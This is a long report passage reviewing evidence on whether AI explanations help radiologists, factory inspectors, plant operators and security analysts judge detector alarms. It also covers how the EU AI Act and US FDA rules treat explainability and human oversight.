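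Adding a stronger language model to an old detector is riskier than replacing the detector. If the language model only justifies the detector's alarms, false alarms stay as frequent but come with more convincing explanations. It would be more useful to have the language model assess the image before it receives the detector's result, and to show the radiologist when the two disagree. Developers would first have to confirm on past cases that the detector is wrong more often when the two disagree, because people readily treat agreement as a sign of accuracy even when it isn't.

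## Do explanations help factory workers, plant operators and security analysts?

Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies of clinicians working with explained AI in medical imaging alone. The evidence from factories, control rooms and security operations centers is much more limited, consisting mainly of one good factory experiment, several simulator studies that test AI support as a whole, and a few small or descriptive studies of security analysts. None of these studies measured whether explanations prevented plant failures or successful attacks.

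### Heat maps on circuit boards

The factory experiment produced an unusually good result for explanations. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect, such as a missing or wrong component. The workers had 13.8 years of experience on average, and they had about ten seconds per board. They all saw a picture of a faultless board and the AI's quality score from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map of where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

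The researchers ran the same comparison with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lesion.

| | Workers: score only | Workers: score and heat map | Radiologists: score only | Radiologists: score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
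| Right AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs followed | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |

Heat maps raised the workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0) and the radiologists' by 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3). Everyone saw the AI's score, so the score alone can't account for either gain.

Workers who saw only the score missed about five of the 28 defects and rejected about eight good boards. With heat maps, they missed about two defects and rejected fewer than one good board on average. They took about five seconds per board either way.

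The workers also caught more of the AI's mistakes, which explanations rarely achieve. But the AI's published accuracy implies that it misjudged only five of the 200 boards, two with defects and three without. By the accounting formula, each worker made on average about 10 more correct decisions where the AI was right, but only 0.5 more where it was wrong. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from workers overruling correct scores less often. They also followed wrong scores less often, and that difference was statistically significant, but five boards are a small sample of the mistakes an AI can make.

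The radiologists' results were less reassuring. With heat maps, they did not find more lesions, and they followed the AI's wrong outputs slightly more often. They improved only by raising fewer false alarms, on about 10 of the 43 healthy X-rays instead of 14.

Heat maps suit circuit boards because a worker can compare the marked spot with the same spot on a faultless board and see whether a component is missing. By contrast, a radiologist who looks at the marked spot on an X-ray may still have to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion or a blood vessel. When the researchers repeated the factory task with people recruited online, who had no experience of inspecting circuit boards, heat maps raised the participants' balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. This fits the theory that explanations help when people can check them easily, since even a novice can see that a part is missing.

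It is less clear that the workers benefited from an explanation. The heat map showed them where to look, and a plain box around the suspected defect might have worked just as well. The difference needn't matter to a factory manager, but it matters for other alarms, because a suspicious login has no visible defect for a display to highlight.

Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of task and one kind of explanation, and that 14% of the images showed a defect or lesion, more than people would normally see at work. The comparison between the groups was still fair, since both saw the same images. But an inspector who finds one defect in a thousand boards may get used to glancing at the heat map and ignoring the rest of the board, and a 35-minute session is too short to show whether that happens.

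Other research also suggests that a factory shouldn't count on a gain of this size. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of heat maps, found that they sometimes helped but often had no effect or made people perform worse. Benefits were less common in tasks that focused on the image than in those that focused on the AI. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps added only 1.5 points. Senoner and colleagues suggest that this was because the clinicians also saw a biased model, which may have lowered their trust. That is possible, but diagnosing respiratory failure is also much harder than spotting a missing component.

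### Control rooms

Plant operators usually work from dozens of readings that influence one another, rather than from a picture with a visible defect, and a change they make may take hours to show its effect. Researchers have studied AI support for this work in simulators, but most of the experiments can't separate the value of an explanation from the value of the AI's advice.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, used a simulated formaldehyde plant. Their system includes an *influence diagram*, in which experts set out the possible causes of a problem, the readings each cause would produce, and how good or bad each response would be. The system calculates the probability P of each cause h from the current readings ε, then gives every action a an expected utility:

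EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | ε)

U(a, h) is the value of taking action a when h is the true cause. The system recommends the action with the highest total value, and a second program, trained by trial and error, helps work out the exact settings.

Suppose the diagram gives a 70% chance that a valve is stuck and a 30% chance that a sensor is faulty. With made-up numbers, opening a bypass has a utility of 10 if the valve is stuck and −5 if the sensor is faulty, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5. Replacing the sensor has a utility of −10 if the valve is stuck and 8 if the sensor is faulty, which gives −4.6, so the system recommends the bypass. But the operator may know that this sensor has already failed twice this week, and she may put the chance of a faulty sensor at 80%. The expected utility is then −2.0 for the bypass and 4.4 for replacing the sensor. She can make that correction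 only if the screen shows the probabilities as well as the recommendation.

In a study of 47 people, Abbas and colleagues compared those who had the system with those who didn't. They report that the system helped people make decisions, reduced their perceived workload and improved their awareness of the plant's condition. However, no group received the AI's advice without explanations, so the advice alone could have produced these benefits.

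Other simulator experiments have the same limitation. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) also used a simulated formaldehyde plant and compared four groups of 23 people, mostly chemical engineering students, with different levels of support. Only the fourth group had AI decision support, and no group received the AI's advice without the rest of the AI system. Abbas and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 32 graduate students used a system to help them identify the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. The system cut both errors and decision time by 25% and raised accuracy by 18%. These large improvements came from the system as a whole, and the students were stand-ins for newly qualified operators.

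In simulator research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022) studied how the level of automation and the demands of the task affect workload, performance and trust, but did not vary the amount of explanation (*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*). *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to control rooms because it separates the effects of explanations from those of the AI's accuracy on people who diagnose anomalies. A similar study with experienced plant operators could show whether explanations help them when the AI is right and do harm when it is wrong.

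Designers already have detailed ideas to test. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, propose a display that shows the most likely diagnosis first. The operator can open a list of other possible diagnoses, with the AI's confidence in each, and see which readings contributed to the diagnosis. The display also compares current readings with the conditions that trigger the plant's procedures for abnormal events, warns if an instrument may be faulty, and estimates how long the operator has before the reactor shuts down automatically.

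Operators can easily check much of this. If a procedure applies only above a certain pressure, for example, they can compare that limit with the gauge. The warning about instruments also helps with something attributions can't, because a feature score doesn't show whether a reading is genuine. But Cho and Lee built the display without testing it on operators, so its effect on diagnoses is still unknown.

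### What the EXPLAIN project delivered

The EXPLAIN project ran from 2022 to 2025 and had 15 partners from Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, including a power company, a mining company and makers of industrial equipment. *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*, a summary by ITEA, the research programme behind the project, lists a guidebook, 70 scientific publications and four prototypes. The prototypes reached at least level 6 on the standard nine-level scale of technical readiness, which normally means they worked under realistic conditions. One partner now sells a vibration-monitoring tool based on the work, and another uses a visual inspection tool internally.

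*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, describes one prototype, a dashboard for unusual events at a large German power plant. It showed which sensors contributed most to the anomaly, what their readings should have been, and similar events from the past. According to the EXPLAIN Project, operators rated the list of sensors as the most helpful part, because it could guide a colleague in the field to the fault. They also valued the comparison between actual and normal readings, which they otherwise had to make by hand. They wanted to open the dashboard when they needed it, rather than have it on screen all the time.

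Some features of a display for a mining plant did not work as intended. People differed in how well they understood the bands showing a forecast's uncertainty, and some found it confusing that the display drew past trends over current ones. Testing only the model's accuracy would not have revealed these problems.

But such ratings don't show whether operators find faults sooner. An operator who likes a list of suspect sensors probably assumes it includes the right one. In the survey by Fung and colleagues, practitioners' opinions of such lists depended heavily on how often the lists left out the attacked component, and a power plant operator can't learn that rate from a demonstration.

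Sales and installations are similarly limited evidence, because a company may buy a tool for its ease of use or because a customer asks for explainable AI. The inspection tool that one partner now uses lets people without AI expertise set up automatic inspections more cheaply. This benefit in setup doesn't show that inspectors judge alarms better. To test that, the company could turn the explanations on and off in randomly chosen weeks and count missed defects and wrongly rejected products. A power plant could do the same and record how long staff take to find the faulty part.

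### What security analysts want

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centers (SOCs) and interviewed 24 analysts. In most SOCs, analysts work in three tiers. The first tier sorts incoming alerts, the second investigates the serious ones, and the third looks for hidden intruders and improves the detection rules.

First-tier analysts mainly wanted a short summary, known signs of an attack (such as a blacklisted web address) and a recommended next step. Second-tier analysts wanted to know how several alerts fitted together into one attack. Only third-tier analysts had much use for the internal workings of the model. Interviewees rarely mentioned using charts of feature contributions while handling live alerts. Rastogi and colleagues also cite Mink and colleagues, who found that machine-learning security tools often lack explanations with enough context to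 act on.

These wishes are sensible and come from people who know the job. But the researchers also found that analysts would accept less accurate output if its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. This suggests that a good explanation could make an imperfect detector usable, but also that a supplier could win analysts' acceptance by improving the explanations without fixing the detector's errors.

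One analyst said that extra information that was only 60% accurate would still save time in about 60% of cases, and that the team would learn from experience when to ignore it. But in the other 40%, a wrong explanation can lead an analyst to investigate the wrong computer or close a real alert, and she may never learn of that mistake.

An example in the paper by Rastogi and colleagues shows how convincing a flawed explanation can look. The log records one failed password for the user "admin", then a successful switch by "admin" to full control of the machine, then an outgoing connection to an unknown address. According to the sample explanation, an intruder guessed a password, gained full control and may have stolen data. The explanation also names a technique from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. But one failed password isn't evidence that anyone guessed the right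 one, and the technique it names applies to Windows, while the commands in the log come from Linux or a similar system. The general suspicion may well be right, but an analyst in a hurry would probably notice the official-looking reference without noticing that it's for the wrong operating system.

Rastogi and colleagues also plotted trust against the amount of explanation. Trust is low with no explanation, peaks with a moderate amount and falls when there is too much. They converted interview statements into trust scores from 1 to 5, so the curve reflects what analysts said rather than what they did. The amount of detail that people trust most may also differ from the amount that leads to the best decisions.

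One paper reports a small pilot of a display that adapts to the security analyst's tier. Analysts handled ten alerts, and the average time per alert fell from 4.1 minutes with basic explanations to 3.3 minutes with the new display. In a SOC that receives 3,832 alerts a day, the average the paper cites, handling them all would take about 33 eight-hour shifts at the slower speed and 26 at the faster one. The paper doesn't state how many analysts took part or how many alerts they judged correctly. It reports that their trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64%, but this doesn't show that they trusted the model when it was right, because a model can be confident and wrong.

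### Comparing styles of explanation

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) measured how accurately 12 analysts and 12 graduate students sorted simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false positives. Rajhans is a manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks. For each alert, an AI recommended an answer with one of four styles of explanation. The hybrid style showed a confidence bar, and users could click a button to see a written rationale.

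| | Confidence bar | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |

Counterfactuals, such as a note that the alert would have had lower priority if the address weren't on a list of known threats, led to more correct decisions than written rationales, but they took longer and required the most effort. People read the rationales quickly, and the students and other novices sometimes accepted them without much thought, as the lay people in the mole experiment did.

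These results are worth following up, but they are not strong evidence. Each person judged only four alerts in each style, so the gap between the best and worst styles is about 16 decisions out of 96. Rajhans varied the order of the styles but doesn't say whether each alert appeared in every style, so the hybrid style may have had easier alerts. This could explain why the hybrid beat the written rationale by 11 points even though the hybrid also included a rationale.

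The experiment can't show whether any of the styles is better than no explanation, because no group saw the AI's recommendation on its own. The confidence bar comes closest to that. The paper also doesn't report how often the AI was right, so people may have done better with some styles because they followed the AI more. The trust score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trust the system, so it doesn't show whether they trusted it at the right times. Rajhans advises caution because of the small sample and recommends larger studies in working SOCs.

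The wording of an explanation may matter as much as its type. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had people sort simulated alerts with the help of an AI that sometimes gave bad advice. Participants, not all of whom were analysts, were more likely to accept assertive advice than advice with qualifications. Those who received misleading advice early tended to stay sceptical, even after the AI improved. But the paper doesn't report the size of these effects, and everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so the experiment can't establish that early mistakes caused the lasting distrust.

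If the effect of wording is real, it is a particular risk with language models because they can write confidently about any alert. Rastogi and colleagues showed interviewees explanations written by an OpenAI model and asked how clear, useful and credible they were. Assertive wording could raise all three ratings without making the explanations more accurate.

There is little evidence from working SOCs to compare with these simulations. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI that filters, ranks or explains security alerts, and only a small subset had tested it in real operations. Most of the others used public data sets or simulations, which can measure a model's accuracy but not how a tired analyst uses its output.

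### One alert, two displays

A log from the paper by Rastogi and colleagues shows why analysts ask for context. Someone at an outside address fails twice within 15 seconds to log in to a company's network as "jsmith". Thirty seconds after the second failure, a login from the same address succeeds. About two minutes later, a monitoring tool flags a suspected 50-megabyte transfer between that address and an internal machine.

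Suppose a detector raises an alarm, and the first display lists the features that contributed most: failed logins 0.32, new address 0.25, data transferred 0.18. The analyst can see roughly why the detector reacted, but she can't tell whether an intruder stole the password or the user, jsmith, mistyped it twice in a hotel, because the list would be the same in both cases.

The second display shows evidence she can check. With invented details, it might look like this in the two cases:

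| Evidence | Stolen password | Employee on a trip |
|---|---|---|
| Log lines | Two failures, a success, a 50 MB transfer | The same |
| Rule matched | Failed logins, then a success from a new address and a large transfer | The same |
| Outside address | No known link to jsmith | The hotel in jsmith's travel booking |
| Account history | jsmith has never used this machine | jsmith copies files to this machine every week |

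The log lines and the rule show her what happened, and the last two rows help her decide what it means. In the first case, she can lock the account, and in the second, she can close the alert, perhaps after calling jsmith.

We can estimate how much the account history helps. In the earlier example, the odds that an alarm was real were 99 to 1,000. Suppose that 80% of real alarms involve a machine the account has never used, compared with 4% of false alarms. If the history shows no earlier use, the odds become 20 times higher, and the chance that the alarm is real rises from 9% to 66%. If the history shows regular use, the chance falls to about 2%. The list of feature scores looks the same in both cases, so it leaves the chance at 9%.

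The second display is more useful to the analyst because it gives her evidence about the case. It isn't strictly an explanation of the detector, which may never have received the travel booking or the account history. An engineer investigating why the detector keeps raising false alarms would still need the feature scores or, better, a test with altered inputs.

The display also has to show the account history whether or not it supports the alarm. A program that collected only suspicious facts would make every alarm look real, just as the similar images in the mole experiment always supported the AI's diagnosis. Outdated records could also mislead analysts. If jsmith changed jobs last month, an intruder's visit to his old machine could look routine. None of the analyst studies described above compared the two displays using the same AI verdict, so the advantage of the second is a reasonable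 prediction rather than a finding.

### When the attack is faster than the analyst

In that log, less than two minutes pass between the successful login and the warning about the large transfer. The analysts in the pilot by Rastogi and colleagues needed 3.3 minutes per alert even with the better display. An analyst who opened this alert the moment the login succeeded would reach a verdict after the transfer had begun. If she had to handle three other alerts first, her verdict would come about eleven minutes after the warning. Attackers who use AI to automate their next steps can shorten the interval further, so a display that saves 48 seconds per alert won't be enough.

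A security operations center (SOC) can let software act first. The software locks a suspicious account within seconds, and an analyst then decides whether to unlock it. She still needs the evidence, but a false alarm keeps an employee from working for a few minutes at most. This suits actions that are easy to undo, such as locking a sales account. Disconnecting a hospital's patient records or a plant's control computer may do more damage than the attack, so a person should probably still make those decisions.

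The software also can't act on every alarm, because most are false. In the earlier example, it would lock about 1,000 accounts a day unnecessarily to stop 99 attacks. If it acted only when the account had never used the machine before, it would stop 79 attacks and lock 40 accounts unnecessarily. The other 20 attacks would wait for an analyst in a queue with 960 false alarms.

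## What do regulators require, and does an explanation meet the requirement?

Some organisations buy explanations along with a detector because they expect the law to require them. The EU's AI Act and the American rules on medical software both address whether people can understand an AI's output well enough to use it or overrule it. Neither requires a heat map or a chart of feature scores, and such an explanation may or may not help people reach that understanding.

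### Which detectors the AI Act covers

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by a law listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment before sale.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before the first were due, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows the Annex III date moving from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the Annex I date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For the detectors in this report, the position in December 2026 is roughly this:

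| Detector | Duties on transparency and oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | Right to an explanation (Article 86) |
|---|---|---|
| Bleed detector sold as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 | No |
| Safety component of a water supply | From 2 December 2027 | No |
| Safety component of a factory machine | Similar duties under machinery law, by 2 August 2028 | No |
| Inspection of products for quality only | No | No |
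| Login detector used only for cybersecurity | No | No |

The last row is based on a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. Annex III covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals are not binding, and the Act's definition of a safety component does not mention cybersecurity.

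A detector in a water plant is harder to classify. If it looks for leaks as well as attacks, it is not solely for cybersecurity, and the recital lists water pressure monitoring as a possible example of a safety component. But the European Commission's draft guidelines exclude functions that merely inform, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. A screen that only tells an operator the pressure looks odd may or may not count as a safety component. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that, under the draft, human oversight alone does not take a system out of the high-risk class, so the supplier can't settle the matter by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

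Chemical plants are not on the Annex III list, so an anomaly detector in one is high-risk only if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment. The Siemens workers' inspection tool would probably not be high-risk, because the Omnibus excludes systems used only for quality control unrelated to safety. The exclusion does not apply if a failure of the tool would endanger people.

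Older systems get a further exemption. A supplier that puts a bleed detector on the market before August 2028 and never significantly changes its design can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Many hospitals could therefore spend years using detectors that the Act's rules on transparency and oversight do not cover.

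### Does a heat map make an output interpretable?

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for "deployers", the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It doesn't specify how to achieve this. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy in tests and any known circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe the human oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the system's logs. They need to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable".

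A heat map alone would not satisfy this wording, since it contains none of the required figures. It also wouldn't show a radiologist how likely a flag is to be real. With the sensitivity and specificity that Alhasan and colleagues reported for commercial bleed detectors, about 27% of flags would be real in a hospital where 2% of scans show a bleed, and about 67% where 10% do. A supplier can't know each hospital's rate, but it could print a short table of these percentages for different rates. The article requires accuracy "metrics" without specifying which, so a supplier might give only sensitivity and specificity and leave radiologists to calculate the percentage of real flags themselves.

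A SHAP chart would need its own instructions, covering at least the baseline and how the software fills in missing readings. Without them, the plant's staff would have another output they can't interpret.

The article does not require anyone to test whether an explanation is faithful, but it does require the instructions to be "correct". For example, a supplier might write that the coloured areas show what the detector relied on. If the method draws nearly the same map after engineers have randomised the network's weights, that statement is false, and a regulator could reasonably treat it as a breach. A supplier who writes only that the map "may assist review" would be safer, because they would have promised almost nothing.

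Nobody can yet say with authority which explanations meet the requirement. A system that follows an official harmonised standard will count as compliant with the duties the standard covers, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for AI providers, on quality management. The others are still in development.

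### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14 of the Commission's text concerns the people who oversee a system. The supplier must deliver the system in a form that lets them understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on it too much. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of something to take into account.

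Explanations could help meet one of these duties but make another harder to meet. Written rationales like those in the mole experiment would appear to help users interpret a product's output, but they would also expose those users to more automation bias than a plain prediction would.

The duty to make people aware of automation bias is also weak, because a paragraph in the manual might satisfy it. A warning doesn't give a radiologist more time or a better way to check a flag. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act concentrates on providers, the companies that supply AI systems, and so does not adequately deal with design and context as causes of the bias. They also discuss how hard the awareness duty will be to enforce. Many of the causes are in the workplace, such as long reading queues or the legal risk some radiologists feel when they overrule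 a detector.

Counting the detector errors that readers catch would give better evidence of oversight than a warning or a heat map. A hospital could do this in a training session by mixing in cases with known diagnoses, including some that the detector gets wrong. If its logs recorded the detector's output, the reader's decision and the later diagnosis, the hospital could also track the figure in daily work. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require such a test.

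### A right for the person affected

Article 86 is the only one of the three that uses the word "right", and it gives that right to the person affected by a decision, not to the operator. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision about her. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

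The right covers only systems listed in Annex III and expressly excludes those under point 2, critical infrastructure. The exclusion probably matters little in a water plant, where an alarm usually leads to a decision about a pump and not about a particular person. The restriction to Annex III matters more in medicine. Patients have no such right for a bleed detector that is high-risk only as a medical device, but they do for a system that triages emergency patients, because Annex III lists that use.

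Suppose a triage system gives a woman a low priority, she waits four hours, and her condition gets worse. The hospital would have to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A SHAP chart might show that her normal blood pressure lowered the score, but not whether a nurse reviewed the score or also considered her pain. A dated record of the score, the inputs and the nurse's reason would explain the decision much better. If the nurse merely copied the score, the chart becomes more relevant, provided it is faithful to how the system calculated the score.

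It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The right applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the Omnibus did not change that date. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so an organisation could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain before then.

### The American test: can the clinician review the basis?

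In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. A 2016 law exempted software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four conditions, listed in Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns. It must work with medical information, give recommendations to health professionals, and let them independently review the basis for those recommendations.

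Most of the detectors in the medical experiments fail the first condition for the exemption because they analyse a CT scan, an X-ray or a photograph of a mole to support a diagnosis. Even a perfect heat map would not make them exempt. They can still reach the market as regulated devices, whether or not anyone can interpret the model.

Explanations matter for software that works from test results and records. Such software must be intended to enable review, so that the professional does not rely primarily on its recommendation, according to the wording reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the conditions. According to the National Law Review, the FDA recommends that suppliers state the intended users and patients, identify the inputs, and describe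 in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and what remains unknown.

A program that recommends a cholesterol-lowering drug might display a published point score, the patient's points and the threshold in the treatment guideline. The doctor could then redo the sum and decide whether the guideline fits this patient. If the program instead displayed a SHAP chart showing "age 0.20, cholesterol 0.15", she would see what raised the score, but she could not repeat the calculation and would not know whether the developers had tested the program on patients like hers. The chart could supply part of the patient-specific information, but not the rest of the list.

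Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA now also considers urgency under the review condition because, in its view, software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review. The agency has not said which decisions are time-critical. The National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider how automated the software is. The concern about urgency is reasonable, since a doctor who has two minutes to decide can't review the basis for a recommendation if the review takes ten.

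The test depends on whether software is intended to let a professional review the basis for its recommendations, but in many of the experiments on reliance, people who could examine an explanation still followed wrong advice. Software that passes avoids device regulation on the assumption that clinicians will check its recommendations. A supplier could show that clinicians do this by measuring how often they reject bad recommendations, but the conditions in the law don't require such evidence.

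### Guidance for industrial systems

The most direct official advice for industrial plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and other national agencies published in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical processes. The guidance creates no legal duty of its own.

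It treats a lack of explainability as a risk, because staff who can't tell why an AI produced an output will find errors harder to diagnose. Its main safeguards are broader. People should stay in the loop and remain responsible for safety, the plant should be able to fail safely when the AI goes wrong, and operators should keep testing the system after installation. It also advises against leaving safety decisions to language models.

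A ranked list of suspect sensors would only partly address the stated risk, because such lists often rank a healthy component first. An independent gauge, a hand-written rule such as the tank equation, and a practised procedure for running the process without the AI would each protect the plant even when the list is wrong. Staff could also use logs of past alarms and their causes to check how often the list had been right.

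### Should the law make explanations compulsory?

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that consumers can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know the reasons for it, and that without explanations the organisations using AI escape scrutiny. On this view, Article 86 is too narrow. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, the article's practical effect is also likely to be limited, partly because it covers only high-risk systems and partly because EU data-protection law already contains a similar right.

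Those who put validation first, such as London and Ghassemi, would rather regulators required proof that a system works. A compulsory explanation can make a poor detector look credible, and the money a supplier spends on it could have paid for another clinical test. If the law requires only that an explanation exist, a supplier can comply with the cheapest one that satisfies an inspector.

BEUC's argument is convincing for the patient in the triage example, who needs an account of one decision and has time to read it. If the system used another patient's blood pressure, she could spot the mistake in a plain list of the inputs but not from an error rate, however carefully measured.

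The case for testing first is stronger for a radiologist deciding whether to believe a flag. Explanations have raised accuracy only slightly on average, and some have made people worse at catching errors, so requiring every detector to display one could do harm. A better rule would require any supplier that names an explanation as one of its oversight measures to report how operators perform with the explanation and with the AI's output alone, separately for cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong. This would be a reasonable demand, since Senoner and colleagues have already made such a comparison with factory workers and radiologists.
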